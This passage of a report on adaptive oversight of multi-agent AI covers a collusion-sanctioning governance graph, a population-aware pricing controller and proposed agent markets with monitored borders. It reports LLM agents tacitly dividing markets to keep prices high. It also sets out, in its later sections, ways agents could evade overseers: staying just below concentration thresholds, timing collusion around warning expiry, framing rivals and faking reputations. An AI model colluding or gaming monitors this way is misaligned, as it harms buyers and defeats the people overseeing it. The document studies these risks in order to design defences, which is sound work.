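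## Oversight that adapts to the agents present

Dayos and ExxonMobil set their tiers in advance, so someone has to notice when an agent no longer fits its tier. Under adaptive oversight, the rules or checks change as the agents or their observed conduct change. An overseer can respond to one agent's conduct, for example by fining it after a warning, or to a change in the whole population. Researchers have tested a system of each kind, but neither test involved a large capability gap.

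### Two firms that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tried to stop pairs of AI agents from keeping prices high. Each agent runs a firm that can make two products, A and B. In every round it decides how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total, with the aim of maximising its long-run profit. The agents can't communicate, but they see past prices, quantities and market shares. If the two firms together make Q units of a product, its price is

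P = 100 − Q/2.

Suppose Firm 1 can make A for 40 dollars a unit and B for 50, while Firm 2's costs are the other way round. If they compete in both products, each firm makes about 47 units of the one it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.33 dollars, and each firm earns 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable output is 60 units. The price rises to 70 dollars and each firm earns 1,800 dollars a round. The agents can reach this outcome without either one proposing it, since each only has to leave its more expensive product to the other.

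The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the output of each product was. Their concentration index is the sum of the squared market shares, which in this example is 0.54 under competition and 1 when one firm makes all of a product. They compared both measures with the levels expected under competition and scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A complete division of the market scores 4.

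### The governance graph

A governance graph is a public list of the states an agent can be in and the moves allowed between them. This one has five states.

| State | What leads to it | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Starting state | None | Not needed |
| Warning | Evidence of collusion | Public notice | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | Further evidence | Loss of 35, 75 or 100% of the round's profit, and at least 200 dollars | Clean conduct, or credits earned by it |
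| Suspended | Persistent collusion | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |
| Credited | Recovery after a fine | Lower fines | Short period in good standing |

A simple program looks for four kinds of evidence: both firms change their output sharply in the same direction, their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominates a product, or a firm specialises in one product. A second program makes only the moves that the graph allows and records them in a permanent log. A fined agent earns a credit after two consecutive clean rounds, which lowers its fine by one level. Before each round, each agent receives a notice of its own status, the other agent's status and how to recover. The graph stays the same throughout a run, and only the treatment of each agent adapts.

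The fines are meant to satisfy pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion is sanctioned, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In the example, the gain is 356 dollars a round. The lowest fine takes 630 of the 1,800 dollars, so it deters collusion if the chance of a fine is at least 56 per cent. With the highest fine, a chance of 20 per cent is enough.

Suspending one firm is a poor remedy in a two-firm market because it gives the other a monopoly. The system used suspension only 12 times and refused 244 requests for it because the collusion had not lasted long enough.

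### No governance, a written ban and enforcement

The researchers compared the graph against no governance and against a written ban in each agent's prompt. The ban covered collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and it mentioned possible monitoring, but nobody enforced it. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each pairing of models. The table gives the average severity.

| Pairing | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
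|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Collusion was severe in 50 per cent of runs without governance, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with the graph. All six pairings did better under the graph than under either alternative. If the graph had no effect, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

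The written ban made little difference overall, though a plain instruction did change how agents running GPT-5-mini behaved in the earlier pricing experiment. The ban may have been harder to apply here because a firm has a legitimate reason to make more of what it can make cheaply. In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that agents may not treat written principles as binding when they can gain by breaking them, so an operator should change the incentives.

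The experiment does not show that the fines were responsible. The notices also advised agents to diversify across products, and specialisation is one of the two things the severity score measures. Some agents might have followed this advice without the threat of a fine. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show whether the fines made a difference.

The score also does not measure prices. If the two firms together cut output to 60 units of each product and split it evenly, the score would be 0, even though the price would still be 70 dollars and each firm would earn 1,500 dollars, more than under competition. Total profits were 16 per cent lower under the graph than without governance, but fines account for some of the drop, so it is unclear how much buyers would have saved.

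Some of the sanctions may have been mistakes. The system warned or punished at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, but 43 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, so at least 34 of those mild runs included a sanction. Either the sanctions worked or some of them were false alarms. Running the graph on two firms programmed to compete would show how often it punishes firms that are not colluding.

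Mixed pairs responded to the graph at least as well as uniform ones. Their average severity fell from 3.2 to 1.8, while that of uniform pairs fell from 3.0 to 1.8. The same graph worked for each pairing without adjustment. However, all three models are relatively small and fast, so the experiment mainly tests mixing models from different developers. It does not show what would happen if one firm were much better than the other at hiding collusion.

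### A controller that knows the mix of agents

An operator may also need to adjust a rule when the mix of agents changes, even if no agent has done anything wrong. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Amazon. Its agents are fixed policies that each decide how much of one product to order. They are not general AI agents and cannot bargain, change their goals or deceive anyone.

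The policies share a limited capacity for receiving deliveries. A controller announces a charge for using this capacity, and each policy treats the charge as an extra cost and orders less. The controller has to choose a charge that keeps total deliveries within the limit.

The right charge depends on which agents are ordering. Suppose a given charge cuts orders from some agent products by 5 per cent and from others by 40 per cent. Total orders fall by 12 per cent if the less responsive products make up 80 per cent of orders, but by 33 per cent if they make up only 20 per cent. A controller that measures only total orders can't tell these populations apart.

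Wang and colleagues therefore gave one controller a summary of the population that divided the products into ten groups by demand. For each group, the summary described how the products had been behaving and gave the group's share of all products and of total demand. Another controller received only totals for the whole population.

To shift the mix, the researchers gave each group a weight proportional to

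u × d^α,

where u is the group's ordinary share, d is its average demand and α sets the size of the shift. At α = 0.5, a group with 100 times the demand of another gets ten times as much extra weight. Average weekly demand per product ranged from about 20 units at α = −0.5 to 635 at α = 0.5.

With the summary, forecasts of total deliveries were off by about 10 per cent for shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction, and by noticeably more for larger shifts. Without it, the error rose from about 13 per cent with no shift to more than 20 per cent near the extremes.

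The next table shows how well the controllers kept deliveries within capacity. It covers only weeks in which, without a charge, deliveries would have exceeded 90 per cent of capacity.

| Population | Average excess, totals only | Average excess, with summary | Weeks more than 10% over, totals only | Weeks more than 10% over, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand (α = −0.5) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
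| Ordinary (α = 0) | 3.7% | 3.1% | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| High demand (α = 0.5) | 11.0% | 6.0% | 41.0% | 25.5% |

The summary helped most when demand was high and made no real difference when demand was low. Even with the summary, deliveries exceeded capacity by more than 10 per cent in a quarter of the high-demand population's busy weeks. An operator that couldn't tolerate such overruns would have to aim below the true limit.

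The summary mattered more than training on varied populations. In one test at α = 0.2, the forecasting model that used only totals had an error of 29.7 per cent, which fell to 23.0 per cent after training on shifted populations. With the summary, the error was 7.9 per cent before that training and 7.0 per cent after it. A summary of about 20,000 agents was enough to manage 500,000, so an operator would not have to examine every agent.

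These results cover the easiest kind of population shift, in which the proportions change but each kind of agent behaves as before. Training covered the whole range from −0.5 to 0.5, which included even the extreme tests. The results don't show how the controller would cope with a new kind of agent, or with one that ordered extra stock early because it expected a higher charge. On real deliveries under reduced capacity, forecasts were off by 11.1 per cent with the summary and 18.1 per cent without it, but the researchers tested the choice of charges only in simulation.

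### Agent markets with controlled borders

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes adaptive oversight on a much larger scale. It warns that many specialised agents could together have a general capability that none has alone. The proposal would keep such agents in a market separated from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Data, payments and code could enter or leave the market only through channels that the operator monitors, and people would approve actions with effects outside it.

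Inside the market, every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a verified legal owner. An agent with a bad record would lose access, and any agent would have to pay a deposit, which it could lose, before taking on a risky task. Automatic halts would resemble those on stock exchanges but would also respond to other signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. They would start with higher fees or speed limits and could end in a general pause.

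The operator would also isolate agents whose test results or computing use suddenly jumped. This rule would respond directly to a change in capability, which neither of the tested systems does. The operator would still find it hard to tell a dangerous jump from an ordinary upgrade.

A completely closed market would be safe but not very useful, since agents are valuable mostly for what they do outside it. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), the right degree of openness will probably vary by sector, and agents for high-risk sectors might first have to pass tests in a closed market.

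*Governing AI Economic Agency* (Donnat) divides the border into six gates: legal status, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing, and the labour market. Each gate can be open, closed or conditional on how the agent works. For example, an agent that can create other agents might make ordinary payments freely but need a person's approval to borrow money or buy shares. The agent could lose access if its abilities or settings changed.

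The main argument for looking at agents and gates together is that two harmless changes can be dangerous in combination. In Donnat's example, a company lets its trading agent use derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) and removes its position limits, but the agent still needs people to sign the contracts. Later, regulators let automated systems enter binding contracts, and clearing houses start accepting their trades directly. The agent can now build up large obligations without anyone signing, although neither the company nor the regulators intended that.

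Donnat's formal model is less helpful on enforcement. It defines an agent's actions as a subset of the actions it is allowed to take. This rules out violations, even though the text says that agents can break rules. A model of enforcement would have to include forbidden actions that agents can still take.

### What exists so far

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, is the closest thing to a working version of these markets. Its contracts have been live since January 2026 and let agents record identities, rate one another and request checks of their work. The standard does not itself enforce a border or suspend agents.

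Researchers have also built environments for testing rules. *House Rules* describes a simulated economy with a poker tournament and a market for code, in which the experimenter can change the scoring, the reviews and which identities are visible. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and vote on rules they write as short programs.

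| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Governance graph | Built and tested in simulated markets with two firms |
| Controller with a population summary | Built; forecasts tested on real deliveries, charges only in simulation |
| Public registry with ratings | In use |
| Market with monitored borders, deposits and automatic halts | Proposed |
| Gates that depend on an agent's settings | Proposed |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. The two successful tests therefore support particular parts of adaptive oversight, not the complete markets its supporters have in mind.

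### Late reactions

An overseer that waits for evidence lets some harm happen first. Under the governance graph, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, and it could be just a warning. In the example, two firms that had divided the market from the start would each have gained about 1,422 dollars by then, and an agent that planned to leave after four rounds could keep all of it.

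Reacting sooner means accusing more honest agents. Suppose an honest firm looks suspicious by chance in one round out of ten. An overseer that acts at once will accuse it once every ten rounds on average. If the overseer waits for three suspicious rounds in a row, and rounds are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any given three rounds falls to one in a thousand. But a guilty firm can then collude for at least two more rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose to miss some early collusion so that they would rarely punish competition.

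The deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose would deal with agents that leave early. In the example, a deposit of $1,422 would cancel the gain from collusion if the overseer always proved it afterwards. If the overseer proved it only half the time, the deposit would have to be $2,844. Deposits of this size might keep out honest agents with little money. They also don't help when an action causes far more harm than the agent's owner could pay for, so the market would still need hard limits on such actions.

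A late response can be much better than none. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) recounts a two-week trial in which agents got stuck in loops that used up resources for nine days. Even a check that took a day to catch them would have prevented most of the waste. The paper proposes acting earlier by letting an agent proceed only when its observed capacity exceeds an estimate of what the overseer can't see. This approach depends on a good estimate, which is hardest to make for a new kind of agent.

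### Agents that learn to steer the overseer

Agents can learn how far they can go without being punished. One condition for lighter treatment under the governance graph is a concentration index of 0.65 or less, which the firms in the example could meet by splitting each product 77 to 23. If they also kept output at 60 units, the price would stay at 70 dollars and each firm would earn about 1,664 dollars, keeping 62 per cent of the gain from dividing the market completely.

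Agents might also exploit the expiry of warnings. In one run, a warning in force in round 5 was due to expire in round 11. If two firms could divide the market for four rounds before each warning and then compete for six until it expired, they would collude 40 per cent of the time without ever paying a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise both dangers but reply that a public graph and a complete log make loopholes easier to find and fix.

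Tomašev and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping the exact thresholds secret and changing them. This would make it riskier to stay just below a limit, but agents may still work out where it is. In the loss-sharing game, agents inferred a hidden rule from what happened to others. More capable agents would probably do this sooner, so secrecy could confuse weaker agents most. It would be better to publish the rules and penalties but choose at random which cases to examine closely.

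Random checks are also needed because an agent's record includes only the violations that the overseer caught. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a fine, that the overseer catches half of the weak agents' violations and a tenth of the strong agents'. After five violations each, 59 per cent of the strong agents would have a clean record, compared with 3 per cent of the weak ones. An overseer that concentrated on agents with bad records would watch mostly weak agents, even though both kinds had behaved equally badly.

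An agent might even get a rival punished. If Firm 2 stops making product A, Firm 1 becomes the only producer and looks dominant, though it has done nothing. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists deciding who is responsible as an open problem. In one run with two GPT-5 Mini agents, one firm faced fines of 100 per cent of its profit while the other was in good standing. The fines may have been fair, but they show how much can depend on blaming the right agent.

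Attackers could also target the people or programs in charge of the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who took control of its central systems could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They want several independent bodies to be able to investigate and intervene. This would help only if no single group could control all of those bodies.

### Bought and reset reputations

Evidence from the ERC-8004 registry suggests that reputation is currently a weak basis for adaptive oversight. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that many registered identities were placeholders, much of the reputation was coordinated, and ratings were cheap to manipulate. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that ratings rarely came with declared evidence that the agents had interacted. In its three sets of figures, removing suspect reviewers left 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent of rated agents with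 no ratings.

If each agent had a verified owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, an owner's bad record would carry over to its next agent. The owner could still set up a new company, so verification would also have to cover whoever controls the company.

*AgentValve* instead limits how much a dishonest agent can gain from a false reputation. Honest agents decide how much to risk on the agents they know. If they will risk a total of 50 dollars on a dishonest agent, it can't raise that limit by creating a thousand fake agents to vouch for it. It can still cheat the others out of 50 dollars, and an honest newcomer that nobody knows will struggle to get business. But the operator can tell in advance how much the others could lose, which an average rating doesn't show.

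### Rules that keep changing

Frequent changes make rules harder to learn, especially for agents that are slow to adjust, and make existing tests out of date. At the earlier figure of 59 test runs per model, a market with ten approved models would need 590 runs for each new version of a rule, even if the tests covered only uniform populations.

Oversight can avoid much of this by keeping its rules stable and changing only how they treat each agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the graph as small as they could, gave each version a unique identifier, and told both agents their current status before every round. Wang and colleagues' controller changes only a charge, which the ordering policies can respond to without information about why it changed. In both systems, agents don't have to relearn the rules whenever the population changes.

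Sometimes the operator will have to change the rule itself, as *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) recommends for review structures that no longer suit the model. Neither of the tested systems shows how well agents cope with rule changes. The fishery could be used to test this, because its agents can pass new rules between rounds. An experimenter could impose the same changes every round in some groups and every ten rounds in others, then compare how often strong and weak agents break the rules by mistake.
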